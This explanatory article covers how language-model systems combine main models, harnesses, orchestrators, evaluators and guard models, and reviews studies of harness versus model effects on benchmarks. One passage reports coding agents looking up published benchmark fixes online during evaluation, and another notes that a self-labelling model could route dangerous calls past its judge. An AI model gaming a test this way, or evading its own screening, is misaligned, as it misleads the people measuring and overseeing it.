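# Orchestrators, evaluators and guard models in language-model systems

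## The parts of a language-model system

A language-model system is software that combines one or more large language models with ordinary program code. Examples include chat assistants, coding tools and the automated agents that companies use for purchasing or customer support. The user sees one product, but it usually contains a model that writes the answer and a program that calls the model and runs tools for it. Often there are also components that score the work or block it.

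### Basic terms

The main model is the language model that produces the answer or action. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call. Many writers call the main model the "base model", but that term also means a model before instruction training. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, notes that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop. It answers one prompt and stops, and anything that looks like memory comes from software that feeds old text back in.

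A tool call is a structured request that the model writes when it needs something done outside the text. For example, the request might contain the name of a database function and the value to look up. According to *How tool use works*, documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, the model never runs anything itself. Other code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and uses the results to choose its next step.

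The harness is the software that runs this loop. It assembles the prompt, passes tool calls to the right program, enforces permissions and stops the run. When the context window fills up, it may replace older history with a summary, which engineers call compaction. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model following instructions. Without such a mechanism, a system can act, but nobody can tell whether it did what it reported.

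An orchestrator decides which model or tool acts next and what input it receives. It may hand a subtask to a subagent, an agent that completes the subtask and returns the result. A router is an orchestrator that picks one model for a request before any model has answered. A cascade is an arrangement that tries a cheaper component first and calls a more expensive one only when needed. An evaluator is any component that scores the quality or correctness of work. It can be a test, a reward model (a model trained to output a score) or a judge (a language model prompted to grade). A guard model decides whether a policy permits an input, an output or an action.

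Usage in the field is looser than this. In the popular formula "agent = model + harness", the harness is everything except the model, including evaluators and guards. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, uses this wide sense and divides the harness into six responsibilities, one of which covers both verification and governance. A separate term, "evaluation harness", refers to the software that runs a system through test tasks and records the scores. Readers need to know which sense of "the harness" a writer means, because a gain from better tools and a gain from a better checker would both count as harness gains under the wide one.

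### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee gives a company's purchasing assistant quotes from three office-chair suppliers and asks it to compare the suppliers and draft an order for 40 chairs from the best one. This invented example follows two published designs. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a procurement agent step by step, and *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) specifies the inputs and outputs of an agent that splits up a user's request.

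First, a guard model checks the input. It receives the message and attachments and returns a verdict of "allow" or "block". It might look for requests the assistant isn't meant to handle, or for a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a document hoping the model will follow it. The guard model allows these quotes.

The orchestrator then receives the request and a list of the available tools and agents, and returns a plan. In the design of Allegrini and colleagues, a language model first determines what the user wants, and sends the user a question if the request is ambiguous ("best" could mean cheapest or soonest). The orchestrator turns the clarified request into a directed acyclic graph, which shows which subtasks must finish before others can start. Here the three supplier checks can run in parallel, the comparison waits for all three, and the draft order waits for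 the comparison.

Each supplier check goes to a subagent. The subagent receives a short brief and one quote, and returns a few lines on price, delivery time and contract status. To find the contract status, it makes a tool call that sends the supplier's name to the vendor database and gets a record back. Another call fetches the remaining budget.

The main model receives the three reports and writes a comparison and a draft order, say 40 chairs at €230 each from the second supplier, €9,200 in total. The evaluator receives the draft, the request and the quotes, and returns a verdict with reasons. Part of the evaluator can be a few lines of code that redo the sum and find that a €350 delivery charge is missing. Another part can be a judge that checks the comparison against a list of criteria. The main model then uses the verdict and reasons to write a second draft, which totals €9,550. Anthropic's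 *Building effective agents*, a guide to common designs, calls this the evaluator-optimizer workflow. The loop ends when a draft passes or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

The final checks cover what leaves the system. A guard receives the proposed action and its details, such as creating a purchase order with a given supplier and amount, and returns allow, block, or hold for a person. In Koch and Wellbrock's scenario, an order above a spending threshold waits for human approval, and the agent issues it only after the policy checks succeed. The employee in this example asked only for a draft, so the system may save the order but not send it. An output check also examines the text of the reply and either returns it unchanged or withholds it. Here the reply passes, and the employee gets the comparison and the draft.

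Few products need all of these steps. Anthropic advises developers to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes, and considers a single model call with examples and retrieval (a search that adds relevant documents to the model's input) enough for many applications.

### What happens next, is it good, is it allowed

In the chair order, the orchestrator decides what happens next, the evaluator judges whether the work is good, and the guard checks whether the policy allows it. These judgments can conflict. Koch and Wellbrock describe a variant of their scenario in which the agent retrieves a stale vendor record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier the company has not approved. The task looks complete, and an evaluator that checked only prices and quantities would pass it. In another variant, a coarse rule blocks every vendor outside the catalogue, including one the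 company needs for a legitimate emergency purchase. That order was good and should have gone through an exception procedure.

Koch and Wellbrock put live permission checks inside the orchestration layer because software can still stop an action there. This is a sensible place for them, but permission and scheduling remain separate questions, and a team investigating why a bad order went out still has to consider them one at a time.

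One model can fill several of these roles. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) proposes a design in which a single frontier model is the only orchestrator and can start copies of itself. The model labels each of its own tool calls as risky or not, and a risky call waits for a judge. If the model labels a dangerous call as safe, the call may never reach the judge. Anthropic reports that a separate model instance for screening tends to work better than one call that both answers and screens, though it gives no figures. Separate instances may still share faults. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a rival design where validated software makes the final decision, objects that checks in ordinary harnesses often share the main model's training lineage and blind spots. A partial remedy, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends, is to compare the observed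 state of the world with the objective instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. For the chair order, this means checking the purchasing database for the draft.

Ordinary code can also fill any of the roles. In what Anthropic calls a workflow, the orchestrator is a script that fixes the sequence of steps in advance and calls models along the way. Anthropic reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process. A sum check can serve as an evaluator, and a list of approved vendors can take the place of a guard model. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) goes further and defines the whole harness as deterministic apparatus, with retries, format checks or human approval around any component that behaves randomly.

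The choice between code and a model depends on the rule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. It describes model-based graders as flexible, but variable from run to run and in need of calibration against human graders. For permissions, Koch and Wellbrock suggest automatic enforcement where the software can observe the event before it happens, the rule is precise, and there is still time to intervene. An approval threshold meets these conditions. They leave "rank suppliers fairly", which does not, to audits and human review.

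### Two meanings of "false positive"

The literature describes the mistakes of both guards and evaluators as false positives and false negatives, but a positive result means something different for each. A guard looks for violations, so its false positives are acceptable content marked "prohibited". False positives from an evaluator are incorrect work marked "correct", because an evaluator looks for correct work.

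| Component | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Share of acceptable items it blocks | Share of prohibited items it lets through |
| Evaluator | Share of wrong answers it accepts | Share of correct answers it rejects |

Suppose a guard checks 1,000 proposed orders, 980 acceptable and 20 prohibited. If it blocks 49 of the acceptable orders, its false positive rate is 5%, and if it lets 4 of the prohibited ones through, its false negative rate is 20%. Although a 5% false positive rate sounds low, about three quarters of the 65 orders it blocked were acceptable. If an evaluator checks 100 drafts, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and accepts 5 of the wrong ones, its false positive rate is 25%. If it rejects 8 of the correct ones, its false negative rate is 10%.

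For a guard, a false negative is usually the dangerous error and a false positive is a nuisance. The reverse is true for an evaluator, because a false positive sends bad work to the user as approved, while a false negative leads to another round of revision.

### Do the parts matter as much as the model?

The argument that systems would matter more than single models dates from early 2024, when Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues published *The shift from models to compound AI systems* on the Berkeley AI research blog. The post defined a compound AI system as one that handles AI tasks with "multiple interacting components". These can be repeated model calls, search components that fetch documents, or outside tools. A later survey, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), specified that further training of a model, with no other components, does not make it compound.

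Zaharia and colleagues gave four reasons for expecting the trend to last. First, they argued that effort spent on building a system can improve results more than effort spent on training a model. In their hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of coding-contest problems and tripling its training budget would bring 35%, while a system that samples many answers and tests each might reach 80%. They cited AlphaCode, Google's contest-programming system, as a real case of the method. Second, they argued that a trained model's knowledge is fixed, so fresh or access-restricted data has to come from outside it. Third, developers can control a system more tightly than a model, for instance by filtering its outputs. Fourth, applications need different levels of cost and quality, while each model offers only one.

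"The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems" supports its case with a list of prominent results rather than a controlled comparison. For example, Google's Gemini scored 90.04% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with a strategy that sampled 32 answers per question, and 83.7% with a simpler prompt. The article acknowledges that comparing the 32-call result with a single call to a rival model had raised questions. It leaves open whether the control logic should be code or a model, but predicts that compound systems will remain the leading approach even as models improve.

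Practitioners now make a stronger claim. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, the software engineer Osmani writes that a decent model with a great harness beats a great model with a bad one, citing personal experience. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) holds that the harness, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. This is plainly true in one sense, since a model without a harness has no tools, but a harness without a model also does nothing. The fact that both are necessary does not show how much improving either one would help.

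The claim to test is therefore that changing the parts around a fixed model affects results about as much as changing the model and keeping the other parts fixed. Headline scores can't settle this because they measure the model and harness together. For example, Koch and Wellbrock cite Stanford's AI Index for a rise in success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% in 2026, but these scores don't show how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the harness. Some comparisons that keep the model fixed do show large gaps between harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 21.5% of a benchmark's hard tasks in one harness and 6.7% in another.

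A gap like that may not generalise, for two reasons. First, a harness that works better for one model may work worse for another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that harness rankings vary across both models and benchmarks. Second, a part can lose its value when the model improves. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the company's engineers built context resets into the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets became "dead weight". Guo and colleagues ask whether the bottleneck lies in the model, in the harness or in the coupling between them, and both findings suggest that the coupling deserves more attention than it gets in the slogans. Guards should be assessed separately in any case, because a guard that works as intended may lower the share of tasks a system completes.

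## The control loop and what the model is allowed to remember

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to put anything the model needs from earlier in the task into the next prompt. Anthropic tried to manage this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adding context resets, which it later found useless. Other choices about what to keep have changed the same model's benchmark scores by tens of percentage points.

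### One pass through the loop

In the chair order, the subagent that looked up a supplier's contract status would go through the loop at least twice. The harness first assembles the context. In an open-source agent that Avala AI documents, each request consists of a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, and schemas describing each tool and its inputs. The subagent's request would therefore contain its brief, the supplier's quote and a description of the vendor database.

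The harness then calls the model and parses the reply, finding any tool call in it and converting it into something a program can run. Harnesses differ in how much variation they accept. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on puzzle games, accepts either free text that contains the name of an available action or structured data with exactly one action. One of its actions also needs two coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to 63, so a reply that picks this action but omits a coordinate is incomplete.

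The harness checks permissions before it runs a tool. Avala AI's agent has rules for each tool that allow a call, deny it or ask the user. Anthropic lets developers attach "hooks", pieces of code that can change or block a tool call before it runs. Some products use a model for the permission check. If the call passes, the harness runs the tool. Avala AI's agent runs read-only calls, such as database lookups, at the same time, but runs calls that change something, such as edits to an order, one after another. The harness appends the results to the history, where they take up space in every later prompt unless something removes them.

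The model usually determines when the loop ends. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, repeats the cycle until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. GitHub's Copilot tool works the same way, and GitHub describes the software that runs the loop as "purely mechanical". The end of the loop doesn't show that the job is finished, because the last message may only be a question for the user, and in coding work the main output is often the edited files. GitHub therefore has separate signals for "the agent has stopped processing" and "the task is complete".

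A developer can also set limits that apply whatever the model does. Anthropic recommends setting a budget by default for agents in production. The length of a run is hard to predict. In Anthropic's examples, a question about which files are in a folder takes two or three turns, while restructuring a login module and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls.

### When the history outgrows the window

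Dozens of tool calls can produce more text than the context window holds. Suppose the purchasing agent looked up a vendor record forty steps ago, and a line in the middle of that record showed that the supplier's contract ended in June. Whether the model can still use this fact depends on how the harness makes room for new text.

The simplest method is truncation, which removes the oldest messages. It needs no extra model call, but it removes messages by age, even if they still matter. The expiry date disappears along with any record that the agent looked it up, so the model may repeat the lookup or continue without the date.

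A harness can instead shorten old tool results. Avala AI's agent tries this first, replacing old results with a marker showing they were cleared. A milder version keeps the beginning and end of each result, but the expiry date would still be lost because it was in the middle. The context still shows that the model queried the vendor database, and the model can recover the date by querying it again if the record hasn't changed. If the model wrote "contract ends in June" in one of its own replies, that sentence stays in the context.

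With compaction, a model usually writes the summary, and a good summary can keep both the date and the reason it matters. But the model has to predict what later steps will need, and it can make mistakes. If it writes July instead of June, the prompt no longer contains the original record that would expose the error. Avala AI's agent summarises only when clearing tool results hasn't freed enough space, and cuts more aggressively if summarising doesn't free enough either.

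The agent can also keep notes outside the window, in a file or database, and read them later. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a game-playing harness in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and refines its own prompt during play. Notes preserve exact wording and can hold far more text than the window. But they contain only what the model wrote down, and they help only if the harness or the model retrieves them at the right moment.

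Rewriting the conversation history also costs money. Providers can reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins with the same text as an old one, but a change near the beginning prevents this. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) lists reducing these cache misses and managing context among the jobs of the Codex loop.

### Why a model without its reasoning starts afresh

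A harness can lose a model's private reasoning as well as the visible history. Many models now write this reasoning before each reply or tool call to interpret the situation and make a plan, and providers often hide it from users. The harness can send it back with the next prompt or discard it.

Suppose a model playing an unfamiliar game has worked out that a blue tile probably opens a door, and moves up to test the idea. If the harness discards the reasoning, the next prompt shows the move and the new state of the board but not the hypothesis. The model has to interpret the whole game again before choosing another move. This uses more tokens, and the model may settle on a different theory and abandon a half-finished plan.

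OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so they probably get little practice at putting everything important into their visible messages. Losing that reasoning would then be worse for them than for a model that has learned to work from notes.

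### ARC-AGI-3: the same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of this because its games come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the benchmark, describes turn-based environments in which an agent must explore, work out the goal and plan its actions. People can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model uses with a human baseline. Anyone can play the 25 public games. For official scores, ARC Prize uses unpublished "semi-private" games, but it has to send them to model providers' servers during testing.

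GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%. When OpenAI's engineers examined its attempts, they found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness kept past moves and brief notes, but it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The engineers rebuilt the harness so that it kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

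OpenAI ran this test on its own model and reported only the combined effect, so the result doesn't show how much each setting contributed. It also doesn't establish that Sol is ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the Opus 5 score came from the official harness and the semi-private games. Adjusting for the difference in games is difficult because ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet Sol did better on them.

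In September 2026 ARC Prize ran both kinds of harness itself, this time with GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

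| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap (points) | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
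| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different effort levels. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap was 35.9 points. The adapter also cost less at every level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved across all the public and semi-private runs, it used 49% fewer tokens, and ARC Prize found that it was about 3.7 times faster.

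Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the adapter with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum. This weakens the case that retained reasoning produced the gain. If "none" really switches private reasoning off, the adapter had little to retain, and compaction or some other difference must account for most of the gap at that level. ARC Prize did not test retained reasoning and compaction separately. It also based each score on a single run, so small differences in the table mean little, and "none" beating "low" in the Standard harness may be partly chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between the two setups, which is at least 35 points at every effort level.

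Astra took unusually good notes in the Standard harness. ARC Prize found that it developed a compact notation for the state of a game and its next moves. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced, and that the player was carrying nothing. With notes like these, Astra scored well above every earlier official result, but still far below its own results with the adapter.

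### Which harness should the benchmark use?

ARC Prize has kept the Standard harness to compare models through one provider-neutral interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, and just as efficiently, should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

Its original concern was that engineers could solve the benchmark for the model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a known environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

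OpenAI objects that a generic harness doesn't measure the model alone. Every benchmark result also depends on settings and prompts, and here they differed from those in OpenAI's own products. A harness that discards reasoning puts a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to use that reasoning. OpenAI recommends comparing models in tests that use the settings people would encounter in practice.

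François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels.

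This is a reasonable compromise. The Duke result is a good argument against harnesses with built-in game strategies, but retained reasoning and compaction contain no such strategies. The Standard score is still useful for comparing models, even if an identical interface doesn't suit all of them equally well. Many reports of Astra's launch, including TNW's, compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW later explained that on the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

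On a rough comparison, context settings mattered about as much on this benchmark as some changes of model and less than the largest one. In the official harness, moving from Sol to Astra added about 55 points, and moving from Sol to Claude Opus 5 added about 22. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives Opus 5's score as 30.2%. Changing the harness added 25 points for Sol on the public games and 36 for Astra at maximum effort, where a score near 100% left little room for more. The games reward an agent for remembering what it has learned, so context settings could easily matter less on other work.

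### Coding in a small context window

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a different method on coding tasks. The control harness gave the model the full conversation in order and ended the run when it no longer fitted in the context window, even if the code was incomplete. The other harness shortened old tool results once the prompt reached half the window. It left the newest four results whole and kept only the beginning and end of older ones. The length limit for these halved each time a result's age doubled. In one run, a 26,684-character result was cut to 512 characters in the prompt. The harness saved the full version and never shortened the task or the model's own replies.

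This version also used ordinary code to detect signs of stalled work, such as a command that kept failing in the same way or repeated reading without an edit. When the code found one, the harness prompted the model to try something else. A few other rules corrected or stopped predictable command errors.

Lewis ran Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, on three benchmarks that use automated tests to check changes to software repositories:

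| Benchmark | Window (tokens) | Tasks | Solved with full history | Solved with shortening and stall detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 | 169 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43,008 | 169 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 262,144 | 169 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49,152 | 316 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 262,144 | 316 | 101 | 99 |
| FeatureBench | 47,104 | 183 | 2 | 3 |
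| FeatureBench | 262,144 | 183 | 5 | 5 |

The gain was large in small context windows, but it disappeared on both SWE-bench sets when the window was big enough to hold nearly every run. FeatureBench is a partial exception. Few runs solved a whole task, but the average share of required tests that a patch fixed rose from 10.5% to 19.6% in the small window and from 23.9% to 30.7% in the large one. The large-window result is weaker evidence because it compared an earlier version of the treatment with a later, corrected control.

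Three other open models also solved more of the 169 Verified tasks in the smallest window, without retuning of the rules. Devstral went from 22 to 53, Nemotron from 16 to 25 and Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54.

Much of the benefit came from letting the model continue. In the smallest window, Qwen3.6 took 6,517 turns with the new rules and 3,280 without them, and it read more than twice as many prompt tokens with the rules. Lewis did not test the rules separately, but shortening seems to have contributed more than the stall detector. According to the activity logs, shortening operated in 140 of the 169 runs, while the detector led to a response in only 31. Lewis ran each task once per version, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but 34 tasks succeeded only with the new rules and 5 only without them.

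Lewis chose a window of 20,480 tokens, less than an eighth of the 175,000 that OpenAI used for ARC-AGI-3, so that runs would reach the limit. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often context limits cause failures in ordinary use. It is more informative about what happens once a limit is reached, which can also happen in a large window if the task is long enough. But the control harness stopped at that point, so a product that already truncates or summarises its history might gain much less from shortening. Lewis did not compare shortening with summaries.

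A larger window also helped more than better use of a small one. With the full history, Qwen3.6 produced 43 solutions in the smallest window and 102 in the largest. The new rules recovered about half of that difference in the smallest window. Lewis ran the window sizes at different times, so this comparison is approximate. When space was plentiful on SWE-bench Verified, the rules cut prompt tokens per turn by about 7% and barely changed the number of solved tasks.

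## Comparing harnesses with the model held fixed

Lewis changed how a harness handled context and stalled work, but companies usually choose between whole harnesses, which differ in their prompts, tools, retry rules and context management all at once. Researchers measure how much that choice matters by running the same model on the same tasks in several harnesses, then repeating the comparison with other models. The results show how much scores vary with the harness and with the model, and whether the best harness depends on the model.

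A comparison of harnesses is fair only if nothing else changes. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) kept the model's weights, the serving software, the context window and the time limit the same. They mostly left each harness's prompts, tool formats and stopping rules alone, because those belong to the harness. Internet access can also distort the result. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first ran coding agents with web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Liu and Han discarded those results and blocked the internet. The adapter that connects a harness to the benchmark can also affect the score. They cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

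### Splitting up the variation in scores

Wang and colleagues describe the score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *r* as a sum of five terms:

*y*ₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ

Here μ is the average of all scores. The model effect αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and the harness effect βₕ is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is the pairing's average minus the sum of those three terms, so it is positive when a model and a harness score higher together than their separate effects would predict. Rerun noise, εₘₕᵣ, is one run's score minus the average for its pairing.

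If every model runs in every harness the same number of times, the squares of the four effects, added up over all runs, equal the total variation. Dividing each sum by the total gives its share. Four pairings from Liu and Han's data show the arithmetic. Each number is the count of tasks solved out of 45 in one run:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 12.5 |
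| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 23.75 |
| Harness average | 17.25 | 19 | 18.125 |

The model averages are 5.625 tasks above and below the overall average. Squaring this difference and summing over the eight runs gives 253.1. The harness averages differ from the overall average by 0.875, which gives 6.1. Without an interaction, Qwen3.6 would solve 18.125 − 5.625 − 0.875 = 11.625 tasks in mini-SWE-agent. It averaged 14, a difference of 2.375, and the other three pairings differ from their expected values by the same amount, so the interaction contributes 45.1. Differences between repeated runs add 2.5. The model therefore accounts for 82% of the total variation, the harness for 2%, the interaction for 15% and noise for 1%.

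The harness effect is tiny because OpenCode did better with DeepSeek and worse with Qwen, and the two results nearly cancel. For a team that has already settled on DeepSeek, the relevant figure is the 6.5 extra tasks, not the 2%. These pairings make the reversal easy to see and aren't typical of the whole study. Each pairing also needed two runs, because one run each can't separate the interaction between model and harness from noise.

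### Harness-Bench: seven harnesses and ten models

The broadest comparison so far has this limitation. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, once per combination. Each task provides a workspace of files, records or local services and specifies what the agent must deliver. Code checks three to seven weighted parts of the result. The score is the total weight of the parts that pass, or zero if the agent tampered with protected material, disclosed sensitive data or took a prohibited action.

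One task involves collecting application documents. A participant has sent a revised résumé, but an earlier declaration is still valid. In the Goose harness, GPT-5.6 Luna kept both documents. In Hermes, the same model downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. Its later checks didn't reveal the mistake, because they covered only the files it had selected.

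The table shows each model's best and worst harness by average score. The last column gives the gap, in percentage points, between the model's highest and lowest rates of full completion, which requires every part to pass. The harnesses with those rates were sometimes different from the two listed.

| Model | Average score | Best harness | Worst harness | Score gap | Full-completion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
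| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | OpenClaw | Nanobot | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.7 | Goose | Codex | 5.1 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.5 | Goose | Nanobot | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.5 | Claude Code | Nanobot | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | OpenCode | Nanobot | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | Codex | OpenClaw | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.0 | OpenCode | Claude Code | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.8 | Codex | Nanobot | 7.4 | 6.2 |
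| Gemma-4-31B | 57.2 | Hermes | Nanobot | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | OpenCode | Goose | 39.2 | 16.1 |

Six of the seven harnesses came first with at least one model. Nanobot, a lightweight assistant, came last with six models, and it accounts for much of the gap in several rows. Without it, the gaps for the three GPT-5.6 models shrink to between 2.6 and 3.3 points.

Yao and colleagues' inspection of 261 runs partly explains Qwen3.8's collapse in Goose. The model made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, 68 of them to a file-reading tool. Goose is designed for models to read text files through the command line, as other models did. OpenCode has a tool with the name Qwen used. But the failed calls came from only 33 tasks, too few to produce a 39-point gap by themselves. Qwen also tended to stop early in Goose, with a median of 5 model calls per task compared with 15 in OpenCode.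 In some runs it worked out the main decisions but never wrote the plan to carry them out.

Stronger models were less sensitive to the harness. The rank correlation between a model's average score and the spread of its scores across harnesses was −0.76, where −1 would mean that every increase in average score came with a smaller spread. Some of this correlation is built into the measure, since a model that fails badly in one harness gets both a lower average and a wider spread. Qwen3.8, for example, scored 65.1 in OpenCode, not far behind much higher-ranked models. Leaving Qwen out weakens the correlation to −0.67. The pattern disappears for full completion, where the correlation is +0.16.

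Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching harnesses to models improves results. They picked harnesses using some of the tasks and measured performance on the rest. Choosing a separate harness for each model raised the full completion rate by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over using one harness for all models, but barely changed the average score.

Later papers still quote earlier versions of Harness-Bench. For example, Liu and Han cite a spread of 23.8 points across six harnesses, which doesn't match the current results.

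The variance formula can be applied to the current scores, with interaction and noise combined because each pairing ran once:

| Models included | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

The harnesses and tasks are the same in every row, yet the model's share of the variance ranges from 31% to 71%. Gemma scored poorly everywhere, so including it makes the choice of model look important. The other eight models in the last row average within five points of each other, which leaves little variation for the model to explain. Even there, about three quarters of the harness effect comes from Nanobot's low scores. A variance share therefore describes a particular set of models and harnesses rather than agents in general.

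### Comparing a new harness with a rerun

Liu and Han reran the same model in the same harness to find out how much of a performance difference between harnesses is due to chance. They tested seven models in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line and never compacts its history. The main test used the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Four of the models also attempted 447 of the remaining tasks.

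No harness led consistently. On the hard tasks, each harness came first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the seventh model. Liu and Han also measured the share of tasks that switched between pass and fail from one run to another. The median share was 13% when they reran the same setup, 13% when they changed the harness, and 26% when they changed the model.

They also checked whether each harness had its own set of tasks that it reliably solved. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases where exactly one harness in a pair solved a given task in each of the two rounds. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 of these cases, and the successful harness changed in the other 7, which is about what chance would produce. Twelve cases can't rule out a modest advantage, but they show no sign of a large one.

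The larger task set gives tighter limits on the differences between harnesses. Averaged over four models, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Of the twelve pairwise comparisons of harnesses on a single model, eight had intervals entirely within ±5 points. A single run can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first round, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both rounds the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

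Small benchmarks make this worse. With 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would reach significance only about half the time. A test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. If Harness-Bench tasks were pass or fail and changed outcome at the same 13% rate, a score on 274 tasks would have a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points from run to run. Partial credit may reduce this noise, but noise of that size would account for much of the 41% in the last row of the variance table.

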